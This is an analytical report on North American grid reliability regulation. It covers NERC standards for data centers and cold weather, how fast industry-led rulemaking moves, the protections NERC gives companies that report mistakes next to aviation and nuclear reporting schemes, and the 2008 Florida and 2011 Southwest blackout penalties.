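The drafts did not require data centers to stay connected during a voltage dip. NERC's drafting team had decided to start with requirements it could finish in 2026, reuse the language of existing standards where possible, and leave out technical details that were still changing. A working group was preparing a separate proposal on ride-through, which would then need its own drafting and voting.

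This order of work is reasonable because the grid's planners cannot set a sensible ride-through limit without knowing how the backup systems will respond, and in July 2024 they did not know. But a data center could have complied with all three drafts and still disconnected as the Virginia sites did.

The industry had approved the standards in a final ballot by mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*), but they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, December 2, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*), but the rules were not yet binding. NERC's plan for further standards is due by March 1, 2027.

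PJM runs the grid in Virginia and much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. In November it asked FERC to approve its own ride-through terms for large computing sites, to guard against incidents like the one on July 22, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. If FERC approves them, some data centers may have to ride through disturbances under a regional tariff before any continental standard requires it.

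### Ten winters of advice

In early February 2011, extreme cold stopped more than 200 generating units in Texas or reduced their output, and the grid operator cut off 4,000 MW of demand. In a joint report that August, FERC and NERC recommended that power plant owners inspect and maintain insulation and heating equipment before each winter, find the parts most likely to freeze, and train staff for cold weather. NERC turned much of this advice into a voluntary guideline in 2012.

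Ten years after the first storm, Winter Storm Uri hit Texas and neighbouring states. POWER Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri* reports that at the worst point 61,305 MW of generation was unavailable and operators cut off 23,418 MW of demand, the largest deliberate cut in US history. The final federal report emphasised that electric and gas utilities had failed to prepare for cold, according to RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Release Final Texas Storm Report*. The same kinds of equipment froze again on a much larger scale, so the guideline had not prepared enough plants, although Uri was a more severe storm and some owners had surely improved their plants since 2011.

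By then NERC was already drafting a binding rule, which a joint report on a January 2018 cold spell had recommended. FERC approved the resulting requirement for winter preparedness plans in August 2021, and it took effect in April 2023, twelve years after the first Texas storm.

A more demanding standard, EOP-012, requires owners to protect generating units against the cold expected at their location. For each unit, owners calculate an "extreme cold weather temperature", the level below which only 0.2% of hourly winter temperatures since 2000 have fallen. POWER Magazine traces three versions of the standard. FERC approved the first in February 2023 but found it unclear about which units it covered and too open-ended about deadlines. The second followed in October 2024, and FERC again asked for changes. The third took effect on October 1, 2025, and gives owners 24 months to repair existing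 freeze protection and 48 months to install new protection. A unit that starts commercial operation on or after October 1, 2027, must be able to run at its extreme cold weather temperature from the first day.

Practice did change during these years. MISO, the grid operator for a region stretching from Manitoba to the Gulf Coast, surveys generator owners each year, and a growing share of its capacity can operate below 0°F. Some owners replaced pipes that tended to freeze, and others connected their heating circuits to control room alarms. In Texas, where a separate state rule applies, the grid operator ERCOT has carried out 4,079 inspections of power plants and transmission sites.

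| Storms | Peak generation unavailable | Demand cut off by operators |
|---|---|---|
| Uri, February 2021 | 61,305 MW | 23,418 MW |
| Elliott, December 2022 | 90,500 MW | 5,400 MW |
| Four storms, January 2025 | 71,022 MW | None |
| Fern and Gianna, early 2026 | Comparable to January 2025 | None |

These figures cover different areas, so a larger number in a later storm does not necessarily mean that plants performed worse. The Uri figure is for Texas and the south-central states, the Elliott figure is for the whole eastern grid, and the January 2025 figure is for the eastern and Texas grids together.

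FERC and NERC now do more to follow up on recommendations. In April 2025, NERC (2025) urged the gas and electricity industries to keep carrying out the recommendations made after earlier storms, and pointed to a FERC web page that shows the status of those recommendations. NERC lacked this kind of tracking in 2003.

### Did the rules keep the lights on in 2026?

The joint review of Winter Storms Fern and Gianna, which FERC announced in September 2026, found that the grid had performed strongly. It attributed this to several factors, including lessons from earlier storms, early orders for generators to be ready, the new cold-weather standards and emergency orders from the US Secretary of Energy. Robb, NERC's chief executive, said that the industry's steps were making a difference, but that the storms had brought the system "close to the edge".

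The apparent size of the improvement depends on which earlier storm is used for comparison. Howland (2026) is headlined *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, but FERC described the outages as comparable with those of January 2025 and better than those in earlier storms. The third version of EOP-012 took effect between those two winters, and outages stayed at about the same level. This is weak evidence against the standard, since the weather differed and owners still had years to install new protection. But most of the improvement since Uri came before the standard's newest requirements, so they can't explain much of it.

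There are other explanations. Robb acknowledged that Fern was less cold than forecast and that widespread school and business closures reduced demand, POWER Magazine reports. PJM reached the same conclusion about its region in its own review, according to the Cape Gazette's *PJM* (2026). The energy secretary also issued 20 emergency orders, which the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts, Saved American Lives During Winter Storms* credits with preventing blackouts. More than 100 local entities used backup power under those orders, including hundreds of supermarkets in Florida.

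ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) records that Texas got through the storm without declaring an energy emergency. But Texas plants must meet the state's rule and pass its inspections as well as meet NERC's standard, so their performance can't show whether the state or federal requirements mattered more. The two may also work best together, with the inspections making owners take both seriously.

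Comparing results before and after a rule can be misleading because regulators tend to write rules after exceptionally bad storms. The next few storms will usually be milder, so performance will appear to improve even if the rule does nothing. Owners may also act before a rule takes effect, and the rule deserves some of the credit only if they acted because they expected it, rather than because they lost money in the last storm.

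NERC (2025) gave FERC some more direct evidence from the previous winter. Owners had reported about 3% of winter capacity as under a corrective action plan, which suggests that they were using the standard's procedures. But NERC also found that forced outages in the winter of 2024–25 were "consistent with historical performance". Companies can comply with a new rule for some time before it has a measurable effect on failures.

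Many plants still failed in 2026. Goggin (2026), a consultant who testified to Congress, calculated that at peak demand during Fern, 25% of gas capacity was out of service in SPP, the grid operator for much of the central plains, and 18% of coal capacity was out of service in PJM. Operators avoided cutting off customers partly because they had enough other supply, and Howland lists power transfers between regions among the reasons. A freeze-protection standard should reduce the number of plants that freeze. Counting blackouts is a poor test of that, because emergency orders and imported power could prevent a blackout even if no owner had insulated any pipes.

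A better test would compare the failure rates of similar units at the same temperature before and after their owners made the required changes. It would separate failures caused by freezing from those caused by fuel shortages, and include units that had not yet made the changes to account for other improvements. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the owners who act first may already maintain their plants well. EOP-012 requires NERC to report to FERC every two years from October 2026 to October 2034, and those reports could supply the data if they link each corrective action to the unit's later performance.

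### Is industry rulemaking too slow?

In *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2024), legal scholars Joshua Macey, Shelley Welton and Hannah Wiseman argue that delegating reliability to an industry-led body like NERC made more sense when regulated monopolies ran nearly the whole electricity system. They think NERC has been too slow to adapt to renewable energy and extreme weather, and that government should take more direct control.

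The three cases give this criticism considerable support. A performance standard for inverters came eight years after the first warning, and a winter rule for power plants took more than ten years. The companies that vote on a rule may also prefer another guideline, which they can ignore.

But most of the delay came before anyone set a deadline. Seven years passed between the Blue Cut fire and Order 901, and NERC's board adopted inverter standards about a year after the order. For data centers, two years passed between the Virginia incident and FERC's order, and NERC filed its proposals four months later. FERC could have ordered rules sooner in both cases. The industry's voting procedure is slow, but the government regulator also let years pass with only advice in place.

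NERC has also changed its procedure. In 2024, after industry voters had rejected drafts of PRC-029 and with FERC's deadline approaching, the board used a special power for the first time. It held a technical conference and put a revised draft to a vote that required 60% approval instead of the usual two-thirds. The draft passed. In 2025 NERC set up a task force to redesign how it develops standards. These reforms weaken the claim that an industry-led body can't move quickly. They do less to answer the scholars' concern about who controls it, since the board acted to meet a deadline that FERC had imposed.

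Writing rules quickly can also mean having to rewrite them. FERC sent EOP-012 back for changes twice, and industry voters passed a revision of PRC-029 about a year after FERC approved the first version. By then, NERC's staff had published guidance on when they would not strictly enforce the original. Revising an unclear deadline in a cold-weather rule probably costs companies little beyond paperwork. Correcting a badly chosen ride-through limit could cost much more, because owners might have to replace equipment to meet the first limit and then replace it again to meet the second. This is a good reason to take more time over the ride-through rule for data centers than over the rules on data and communication, but it became weaker on July 22, 2026, when the same kind of failure happened again at more than twice the size.

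## What “non-punitive” means in NERC's program

The rules on solar plants, freezing power stations and data centers all grew out of studies that relied on companies' own records of what had gone wrong. A company that hands over such records will want to know what NERC can do to it as a result. People often call safety reporting programs "non-punitive", but the word can refer to at least six protections, and a program may offer only some of them.

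### Six protections

- Immunity from penalty means that the regulator will not punish a violation that a company has reported, even if it could prove it.
- A bar on evidence stops the regulator from using the report to prove a violation, although it may still prove the same violation from other records.
- Confidentiality limits who may see the report.
- Anonymity in publication keeps the company's name out of whatever the public and other companies read.
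- Separation of analysts from enforcers means that the people who study reports work apart from the people who punish violations, preferably in another organization.
- Leniency for those who report means a smaller penalty, or sometimes none, at the regulator's discretion.

Only immunity reliably protects a utility from being penalized for a mistake it reports. Suppose a utility reports that its operators ignored an alarm. If the program offers only confidentiality, the utility's customers and rivals never hear of the mistake, but the regulator that received the report can still fine the utility. A rule against using the report as evidence would stop the regulator from citing it, but the regulator could ask for the control room's recordings and prove the same thing from those. Anonymity protects the utility from embarrassment and perhaps from lawsuits, but not from a regulator that already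 knows its name.

### What NERC grants

Confidentiality and anonymity are the two of the six that NERC grants most clearly. Version 4.0 of the Event Analysis Process requires NERC and the Regional Entities to treat as confidential any information that a company designates as confidential during an analysis. The company, NERC or the Regional Entity can also label details as critical energy infrastructure information, a category for facts that might help an attacker. Published lessons omit details about a manufacturer's products unless someone has first discussed them with the manufacturer. This may be why the 2019 lesson on firewalls did not name their manufacturer.

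The reports are confidential, but by taking part, a US company acknowledges that NERC may give them to government authorities that ask for them, under Section 1500 of NERC's Rules of Procedure. The main authority is FERC, which can impose penalties itself. Section 1500 doesn't give the company a veto. NERC normally tells the company about FERC's request and tells FERC that the material is confidential, but FERC can instruct NERC not to notify the company. Section 1500 also covers audit papers and investigators' files, so it is a general rule about sensitive information, not a special protection for people who report mistakes.

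NERC has a separate procedure for major disturbances, Appendix 8 of its Rules of Procedure. The version in NERC (2014) requires everyone on an analysis team to sign a confidentiality agreement, so that they can have "open and unconstrained discussions". They may not use what they learn for anyone's commercial benefit, and may not share it with people who haven't signed unless a law or an order from a court or regulator requires it. These duties last five years.

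The agreement also describes the information as available "solely for purposes of the Event Analysis". This does not necessarily rule out using it for enforcement, because Appendix 8 treats the search for violations as part of the analysis. Its list of questions for investigators includes which standards applied and what violations occurred. The appendix also assigns NERC's compliance staff to do a compliance review, and its suggested outline for the final report has a chapter on standards and compliance. In a smaller analysis, the leader may do without a compliance team but must still refer all compliance issues to NERC's Director of Compliance.

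So NERC does not really separate analysts from enforcers. They may work in different departments, and most engineers who study disturbances have no part in deciding penalties, but under Appendix 8 these engineers must report the violations they find. Version 4.0, which governs ordinary events, has no such requirement, but it also doesn't stop a Regional Entity's analyst from showing a report to a colleague who enforces standards.

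Nothing in Version 4.0, Appendix 8 or Section 800 of the Rules of Procedure, which covers NERC's analysis of disturbances, promises immunity or bars the use of a report as evidence. Version 4.0 is "voluntary" only in that a company may decline to write the analysis. The company must still send notices and produce records.

The remaining protection is leniency, which NERC offers through its enforcement program. Under its Sanction Guidelines, disclosing a violation before NERC or a Regional Entity detects it counts in a company's favour. This credit is for self-reports, and an event report does not automatically earn it.

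### The "learning" organization of 2010

NERC designed its present system of event analysis about three years after it gained the power to fine. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2010), filed after a FERC conference that November, described NERC's plan to become a "learning" organization. NERC wanted to improve compliance as much by educating the industry as by enforcing rules, with enforcement as a "backstop".

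Tom Galloway, NERC's chief reliability officer, explained the plan for event analysis at the conference. He had held several positions at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which nuclear plant operators inspect and advise one another. Two weeks before the conference, INPO's chief executive was due to speak to NERC's board, according to NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees* (2010). NERC's leaders were clearly interested in the nuclear industry's approach, but they could not simply copy it because INPO, unlike NERC, has no power to fine anyone.

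By then, NERC was trying out the new procedure with several companies. As in the present process, the field trial sorted events by significance, and companies analyzed their own events, subject to review by NERC and the Regional Entities. In a later presentation, NERC (2012) explained that the trial met a need for a systematic, predictable and transparent process.

The trial linked learning to enforcement. Galloway told FERC that event analysis and compliance were "NOT an either or proposition". The procedure called for a company to evaluate whether the event raised any compliance problems while it looked for the causes. The Regional Entity and NERC would then check the company's conclusions, and they could still open their own compliance investigation.

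In return, Galloway wanted NERC to give "significant enforcement moderation" to companies that examined themselves critically, reported candidly, checked how far a problem extended and corrected it thoroughly. Companies that did the opposite would face significantly harsher treatment. Gerry Cauley, NERC's chief executive at the time, similarly thought penalties should encourage or discourage particular kinds of behaviour, and he worried that NERC put too much weight on giving similar fines for similar violations.

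The drawback of this approach is that a company can't be sure in advance how much credit it will get for being candid. A fixed discount would be more predictable, but it would also go to a company that reported promptly and then did little to fix the problem.

NERC also had a practical reason to want fewer formal cases. Since 2007, NERC and the Regional Entities had identified 5,487 possible violations. Of these, 3,003 were still open, and about 200 more came in each month. Companies had reported nearly half of the open cases themselves. Cauley complained that everyone tended to treat all violations as equally important, and that processing the cases did not in itself make the grid more reliable.

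FERC was willing to simplify the treatment of minor violations as long as they still counted in a company's compliance history. Its *Order on the Electric Reliability Organization's Three-Year Performance Assessment* (2010) encouraged NERC to consider a "parking ticket" approach, in which NERC would report minor cases in groups. FERC was more wary of a "warning ticket", because a company might be warned about a bad practice without the warning counting against it the next time. NERC agreed that violations handled through the new procedure would also become part of a company's compliance history. A company could therefore pay no fine for a small violation but face a larger penalty for a later one because of it.

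Cauley suggested a different kind of protection in February 2011. According to minutes published by NERC (2011), he proposed putting a new standard into effect on a trial basis, with audits and feedback, so that companies could learn "under a test environment rather than in an enforcement environment". This would have given companies temporary immunity while they learned the new standard, but it would not have helped a company whose event report showed that it had broken an existing one.

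In March 2011, NERC answered FERC's order with a filing in docket RR09-7 (NERC, 2011). The filing discussed event analysis together with situation awareness, reliability assessment and performance measures, and put compliance monitoring and enforcement under a separate heading. NERC divides its work the same way, but the separate headings gave companies no more protection than Galloway had described. Four months before the filing, he had told FERC that NERC and the Regional Entities "can and will" investigate selected events for violations.

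Leniency did become more formal. In September 2011, NERC (2011) set out three ways to deal with a possible violation: a notice of penalty, dismissal, or a new "find, fix, track and report" filing, which carried no fine and was for lower-risk problems that the company had corrected. The choice would depend on what had happened and why, which standard was involved, and the violation's actual and potential risk. In 2015, FERC approved a still simpler treatment, the "compliance exception", for minimal-risk violations.

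None of the six steps in Version 4.0 involves a company evaluating its own compliance. This probably makes an event report easier to write, because the engineers can concentrate on causes. But a company may therefore send the report without anyone having checked whether it describes a violation.

### FERC's access to NERC's databases

In 2015, NERC and FERC disagreed over FERC's access to NERC's data, since access would also let FERC decide how to use it. NERC keeps databases on generator outages, transmission outages and "misoperations", when protective equipment acts when it shouldn't or fails to act when it should. FERC proposed that NERC give it continuing access to all three so that it could judge for itself whether the grid needed new standards and understand the data behind NERC's assessments.

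NERC and much of the industry objected. They argued that NERC already supplied FERC with analyses and could answer specific requests, and that wider access would put confidential information at risk. They also worried that companies would become less willing to volunteer information to NERC. FERC argued that it had to approve or reject NERC's standards, and would struggle to do that well if it saw only NERC's conclusions.

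FERC got most of the access it wanted. Its Order No. 824, issued in June 2016, required NERC to give it continuing, non-public access to the three databases. The order excluded data that companies provide voluntarily and data about facilities outside the United States.

This was a sensible compromise. A company that has to report an outage can't legally respond to FERC's access by withholding the report, whereas a company that volunteers information can stop. Despite the limit, FERC can still ask NERC for a particular voluntary event report. The regulation from Order No. 824 also doesn't prohibit FERC from using the data in an enforcement case.

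### Four other ways to protect reports

Aviation and nuclear power have dealt with the same problem differently. So has a group of transmission companies that shares information outside NERC.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others about mistakes and hazards. It grew out of a crash near Washington in December 1974, when an airliner descended too early and hit a mountain. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place about six weeks earlier, but the warning had stayed within their company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them, pays for the system, and NASA runs it. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report.

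A federal regulation bars the FAA from using these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on. The FAA also waives a fine or suspension if a pilot broke a rule inadvertently, has a clean record for the past five years and reported within ten days, but it may still record that the pilot committed a violation. Because the violation must be inadvertent, it is hard for pilots to break rules deliberately and avoid the penalty by filing a report.

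The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency independent of the FAA, investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It can demand evidence but cannot fine anyone. Federal law prevents people who sue for damages from using the board's report as evidence, although they can use the factual material its investigators gather. The board names airlines in its reports and publishes most of the evidence. The FAA takes part in the investigations and can start its own enforcement case. The board can work with so little secrecy because an airline can't hide a crash.

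Nuclear operators founded INPO in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, visit each plant regularly and give it a confidential rating. The industry's insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. A poor rating can therefore embarrass an operator and raise its premiums, even though INPO cannot fine it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, enforces safety rules separately. Its staff can read INPO's evaluations, but the public generally can't.

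The North American Transmission Forum (NATF) applies this approach to the grid. It began within NERC and later became a separate organization, and Galloway later led it. Member companies review one another's practices and discuss events in confidence. The forum can't fine its members, and its confidentiality doesn't exempt them from NERC's standards.

| Protection | NERC event analysis | ASRS | NTSB | INPO | NATF |
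|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity from penalty | No | Yes, for inadvertent violations that meet the conditions | No, the FAA can still penalise | No, the NRC can still penalise | No, NERC can still penalise |
| Bar on evidence | No | Yes, in FAA enforcement, except for accidents and crimes | Only in lawsuits for damages, and only for the board's own report | No specific legal bar | No specific legal bar |
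| Confidentiality | Yes, but government authorities can obtain reports | Yes, except for accidents and crimes | Little | Yes, but NRC staff can read evaluations | Yes, among members |
| Anonymity in publication | Yes, in lessons learned | Yes | No for companies, usually yes for individuals | Evaluations stay unpublished | Discussions of events stay unpublished |
| Separation from enforcers | Partial, within the same organization | Yes | Yes, though the FAA takes part | Yes | Yes |
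| Leniency for those who report | For self-reports, not automatically for event reports | Yes, through the waiver | No | None from INPO, but the NRC may give credit for problems a plant finds itself | None from the forum, but members can self-report to a Regional Entity |

ASRS gives people who report incidents more protection than NERC does, but its task is easier. Most of its reports come from individuals and describe incidents in which nobody was hurt. NASA can remove a pilot's name and still have a useful account of a confusing runway sign. A large grid disturbance involves a few identifiable companies, and any engineer in the region could probably guess which ones. NERC also has to go back to those companies for more data to analyze the disturbance properly, so it can't discard their names at the start.

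INPO and NATF keep enforcement out of the discussion by being separate from the organizations that enforce the rules. But a company that doesn't belong may never hear the lesson, and the public can't easily tell whether the members are correcting or protecting one another. NERC has the advantage of publishing its lessons to the whole industry, but it has chosen an arrangement in which the same organizations receive the reports and enforce the rules.

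### A violation its author had not noticed

Suppose lightning strikes a transmission line in 2026, and relays disconnect it correctly. But relays also disconnect two neighbouring lines that have nothing wrong with them. The system was not designed to lose all three lines, so this is a Category 1 event. The owner's engineer writes an honest brief report, explaining that an old relay had drifted out of adjustment and mentioning that technicians last tested it in 2017.

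The engineer thinks this date is harmless because the company's maintenance database lists the relay as a modern, self-monitoring model. PRC-005, the standard on maintaining protective equipment, allows up to 12 years between tests for those. The relay is actually an older, unmonitored model, which the owner must test at least every six calendar years, and the test was due by the end of 2023. Nobody at the company has noticed, but an analyst at the Regional Entity recognises the model number.

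Confidentiality does not help the company here, because the analyst works for the Regional Entity, which is entitled to read the report and also enforces PRC-005. Any lesson will leave out the company's name, but the Regional Entity already knows it. If NERC were leading a major analysis under Appendix 8, the team would have to refer the violation to the Director of Compliance. For this smaller event, Version 4.0 leaves the analyst free to tell the company first, tell the enforcement staff first, or do neither.

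Who finds the mistake first could matter a good deal. If the company finds it first while rereading its own report, it can file a self-report and expect credit. If the analyst finds it first, the Regional Entity could reasonably argue that the company disclosed a test date but not a violation. The company could answer that without its honest report, the Regional Entity would never have known about the violation. Both arguments have some merit, and the Sanction Guidelines leave room for judgment about how much credit to give.

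Barring the report as evidence would not solve the problem. Enforcement staff would already know from the report where to look, so they could ask for the relay's maintenance records and prove the violation without citing the report. To protect the company fully, NERC would have to promise not to pursue anything it discovered because of the report. That promise would be much harder to administer, because NERC would have to show in every later case that it had learned of the violation some other way.

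The relay is probably not the only one with a wrong entry in the database. If the company checks, it might find 40 more overdue relays. That search is the most valuable possible result of the event, since each of those relays could disconnect a healthy line in the next storm, but it could also turn one violation into 41. A company that fixed the one relay and didn't check the others would face a smaller enforcement case, unless somebody later found the rest.

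NERC's treatment of the violation will depend mainly on risk. If the company had found the overdue test during a routine check, before the lightning, the violation might well have qualified for a compliance exception. But the relay has now helped put three lines out of service, so the Regional Entity may judge that the risk was more than minimal. NERC may therefore be least lenient toward the violations that event analysis is most likely to reveal, those that contributed to an actual disturbance.

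Under rules like those of ASRS, the company would probably avoid a penalty, because the violation was inadvertent and the company reported the event promptly. Its peers at NATF would tell it about the overdue test and press it to check the other relays, but would let the company decide whether to approach its Regional Entity. If this had been an aircraft accident, the NTSB would have published the full details of the missed test and left any penalty to the FAA.

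Complete immunity would be a mistake here. A more careful company might have audited its database in 2024, found the same error and reported it, and the violation would have become part of its compliance history. It would be odd to treat the company that waited for a disturbance more leniently. But this company didn't conceal anything, and it has the records that would identify the other 40 relays. It would be better for NERC to treat the disclosure as a self-report if the company files one promptly after hearing from the analyst, checks all its relays and corrects what it finds. NERC already has the discretion to do this, but without a written commitment, the engineer who includes the test date can't know whether it will.

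## Whether the threat of penalties reduces reporting

The engineer who mentioned the relay's test date did not know that it revealed a violation. An engineer who did know might have left it out. People who want NERC to go easier on companies that report usually have this kind of case in mind, and their argument has four steps:

1. Companies know things about their failures that NERC and FERC cannot easily find out.
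2. Describing these things candidly raises the penalty a company can expect.
3. Companies therefore leave things out or describe them vaguely.
4. The grid loses more from the missing information than it gains from the penalties.

There is good evidence that companies know more than their regulators, but much less that fear of penalties stops them from reporting what they know, or that their silence does more harm than the penalties do good.

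### What companies know that regulators don't

In 2011, NERC told FERC that companies had identified 70% of all compliance problems themselves, according to FERC's *Order Accepting with Conditions the Electric Reliability Organization's Petition* (2012). This figure overstates how much they volunteered, because it can include self-certifications and reports made just before a scheduled audit, when companies may have expected the auditors to find the problem anyway. Still, most of the evidence about a failure starts out in a company's own maintenance records and the memories of its staff.

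The main objection is that others can detect a large disturbance without a company's help. When a big power plant trips, frequency changes across the whole interconnection, and anyone with the right instrument can measure it. Regulators depend much more on companies to learn about near misses and why a failure happened.

### What a violation usually costs

Between June 2008 and March 2012, NERC filed 561 penalty notices covering more than 3,100 violations. The penalties totalled about $18 million, or less than $6,000 per violation. Many companies paid nothing. First and Faugust report that of the 564 penalties NERC filed in one batch in October 2009, 541 were for zero dollars and the other 23 totalled $91,000. Penalties this small would give a company little reason to hide a typical violation.

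But FERC's own penalties can be much larger. One settlement over a 2008 blackout in Florida cost $25 million, more than the combined penalties in all of NERC's notices over those four years. A lawyer who reviews an event report before it goes out has to consider the rare large penalty as well as the average one.

Companies also faced a lot of paperwork. In the early years, even a minor violation with no fine could lead to a settlement agreement, a form restating the agreement, a formal plan for fixing the problem, and documents certifying and verifying the fix. For a small violation, this work may well have cost more than the fine. The engineer who made the mistake may also fear the employer more than FERC, and NERC's promises can't change that.

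### Why self-reports don't measure candor

Of the 5,487 possible violations on record in November 2010, NERC and the Regional Entities had closed 1,219 through penalty notices and dismissed 1,265. NERC said companies had reported over 1,300 of the rest themselves. Galloway called this high level of self-reporting a "significant positive cultural indicator". NAES, a power industry contractor, says NERC still uses high levels of self-reporting as an indicator.

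These numbers don't measure how candid companies are in their event reports. Companies get credit toward a smaller penalty for self-reporting a violation, but not automatically for submitting an event report. The threat of a penalty could therefore lead to both more self-reports and vaguer event reports. For example, a company could promptly report paperwork violations but have a lawyer remove a damaging detail from its account of a blackout.

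No one knows how many violations companies found but did not report. The number of reported violations also changes when the rules change. More than half of the violations received in late 2010 concerned new cyber security standards. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* reports that five cyber standards accounted for more than 800 violations that year, while the most-reported operations and planning standard accounted for 89. *Oversight Trends Update* (2026), from WECC, the Regional Entity for the west, lists companies' internal controls and new versions of standards among the "many factors" that affect the number of self-reports.

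Hospitals have the same difficulty. Amy Edmondson, in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), found roughly a tenfold difference in the rate of detected medication errors across eight hospital units. The units with more supportive nurse managers tended to have higher rates, apparently because their nurses were more willing to talk about mistakes. Eight units are too few to prove much, but the study shows how openness about errors can make an organization look more dangerous.

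A better test for the grid would compare companies' event reports with independent records of the same events, to see whether companies more often omit facts that would reveal a violation. NERC holds much of the data for such a study, but nobody seems to have published one.

NERC appears to believe that fear of enforcement discourages openness. In November 2024 it proposed an "abeyance period" after some new standards take effect, so that companies could share their experiences "without fear of potential noncompliance". Cauley had suggested something similar in 2011. This evidence is useful because it comes from the enforcer, but it concerns new standards, which companies may break while still learning them, and gives little idea of what companies leave out of event reports.

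### Florida, 2008

On February 26, 2008, a short circuit occurred at a substation near Miami. Protective equipment should have isolated it, but a Florida Power & Light (FPL) engineer had manually disabled both the main protection and the local backup, according to the company's account in Troutman Energy Report's *FPL Hopes to Settle Investigation into 2008 Blackout with FERC* (2009). Florida lost 22 transmission lines and 4,300 MW of generation. Morgan Lewis (2009) puts the lost customer demand at 3,650 MW and White & Case's *NERC Case Notes* at 3,560 MW, so two digits are probably swapped in one of the figures.

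FERC, NERC and the Florida Reliability Coordinating Council (FRCC), then the Regional Entity for most of Florida, took part in a formal, non-public investigation of both the causes of the blackout and possible violations. The engineering findings were therefore part of the enforcement case from the start.

FPL agreed to a $25 million penalty. Under FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2009), $10 million went to the US Treasury and $10 million to NERC, and FPL could spend the other $5 million on approved reliability measures. The settlement resolved what the order calls "possible violations". Five months later, FRCC agreed to pay $350,000 for its own part in the blackout, according to FERC (2010), even though it had helped with the investigation.

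Knowledge Problem's *NERC, FERC, and FRCC Agree on 2008 Florida Blackout* explains that NERC received half of FRCC's penalty and used it to offset operating expenses that utilities would otherwise have funded. NERC therefore had little to gain from a larger fine, but a company may still dislike explaining its mistakes to an organization that receives part of the penalty.

The case is weak evidence that penalties keep companies from disclosing what went wrong. FPL could not hide a blackout that affected millions of people, and it described the engineer's action in a filing to investors while it was still hoping to settle.

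### The Southwest, 2011

On September 8, 2011, a technician for Arizona Public Service skipped a step while taking equipment out of service, and a major transmission line tripped. Over the next 11 minutes the failure spread through parts of Arizona, southern California and northwestern Mexico, and about 2.7 million customers lost power. The N-1 criterion required the system to survive the loss of that line. In April 2012, a joint report by FERC and NERC staff found that operators had not been meeting the criterion, mainly because they had planned poorly and knew too little about conditions on neighbouring systems.

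FERC's enforcement office and NERC then pursued six organizations, which settled in 2014 and 2015.

| Organization | Penalty |
|---|---|
| WECC, as reliability coordinator | $16 million |
| Imperial Irrigation District | $12 million |
| California Independent System Operator | $6 million |
| Arizona Public Service | $3.25 million |
| Southern California Edison | $650,000 |
| Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency | None |

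The penalties total $37.9 million, though the organizations could spend much of that on improving reliability, including $13 million of WECC's share and $9 million of Imperial's.

Arizona Public Service, whose technician set off the blackout, paid less than a tenth of the total. Most of the money was for weaknesses in planning, monitoring and coordination, which the joint report had also covered. The report therefore very probably guided the enforcement case, although FERC could have demanded the evidence without it.

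This case supports the argument better than Florida does. The blackout in San Diego was obvious, but investigators needed internal studies and operators' accounts to learn why the loss of one line had caused so many other failures. A company that saw the same agencies first ask about its planning and then penalise it for poor planning might well be more guarded the next time, but the settlements can't show whether any company was.

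In both cases, FERC also penalised the regional body, FRCC or WECC, because it had been coordinating the grid as well as enforcing the standards. A regional body that might share the blame for a blackout has its own reason to prefer a vague report. WECC has since given up the coordinating role.

### Dropping fines for minor violations

By September 2011 NERC and the Regional Entities had about 3,300 active cases. They were closing about 176 a month, fewer than were coming in. NERC responded with a program called "find, fix, track and report," which carried no fines. The first filing covered 117 possible violations at 59 companies.

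FERC accepted the program in March 2012 but limited it to violations that posed a minimal risk, and it required a company officer to swear that the company had fixed the problem. If that statement turned out to be untrue, NERC would have to file a formal penalty notice and date the violation from its first day.

NERC wanted to keep the companies' names out of the public filings, but FERC insisted on publishing them even when a company avoided a fine, except in sensitive cases such as cyber security. FERC argued that other companies could learn from the cases, and that state regulators and the public should know about them.

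One of the first cases closely resembled the start of the Florida blackout. A technician had to drill holes in a substation floor and worried that the vibration would trip a 345 kV line. He disabled its main and backup protection, and told the grid operator four minutes later. No short circuit occurred in those four minutes. NERC called the actual risk minimal, and the company paid no penalty.

FERC objected that NERC should not judge risk on a "no harm, no foul" theory. The objection is sound, because disabling both layers of protection is just as careless when nothing goes wrong. But treating near misses more leniently lets companies report them with less risk of a large penalty, which is useful because they are the easiest failures to hide. The largest penalties follow blackouts, which companies can hardly conceal, though they may still be vague about the details.

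Self-reports showed no clear change after fines for minor violations ended. FERC's *Order on Compliance Filing* (2013) records that they fell slightly in three regions, rose in three and did not increase in the other two. If fear of fines had been suppressing many reports of minor violations, self-reports should have risen. This is some of the only before-and-after evidence from the grid, but it is a weak test, because most minor violations had carried little or no fine before and NERC thought that companies were also making fewer beginners' mistakes.

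The program sped up enforcement, with NERC's average filing rate rising from 102.5 violations a month to 151.25. FERC's staff checked 100 of about 820 cases and agreed that all 100 belonged in the program. NERC found that the Regional Entities were not judging risk consistently, but FERC still let the program include some moderate-risk violations and gave companies up to 90 days after publication to finish their repairs.

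The compliance exceptions that FERC approved in 2015 went further. According to FERC's *Order Conditionally Accepting Compliance Filings* (2015), they generally don't count in a company's history when NERC sets a later penalty, although a company that repeats the same problem can lose this treatment. Companies with good internal controls can also keep a log of minimal-risk violations instead of reporting each one separately. The Regional Entity must first formally review the company's controls, and it then checks every entry in the log.

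NERC also changed how it monitors companies. Its early program audited every company on the same applicable standards, regardless of size or importance to the grid. Regional Entities now choose what to examine based on each company's risks. FERC asked NERC for examples of how a company's use of alerts and lessons learned affects that choice. Companies may legally ignore this advice, but how they respond to it could still affect their next audit.

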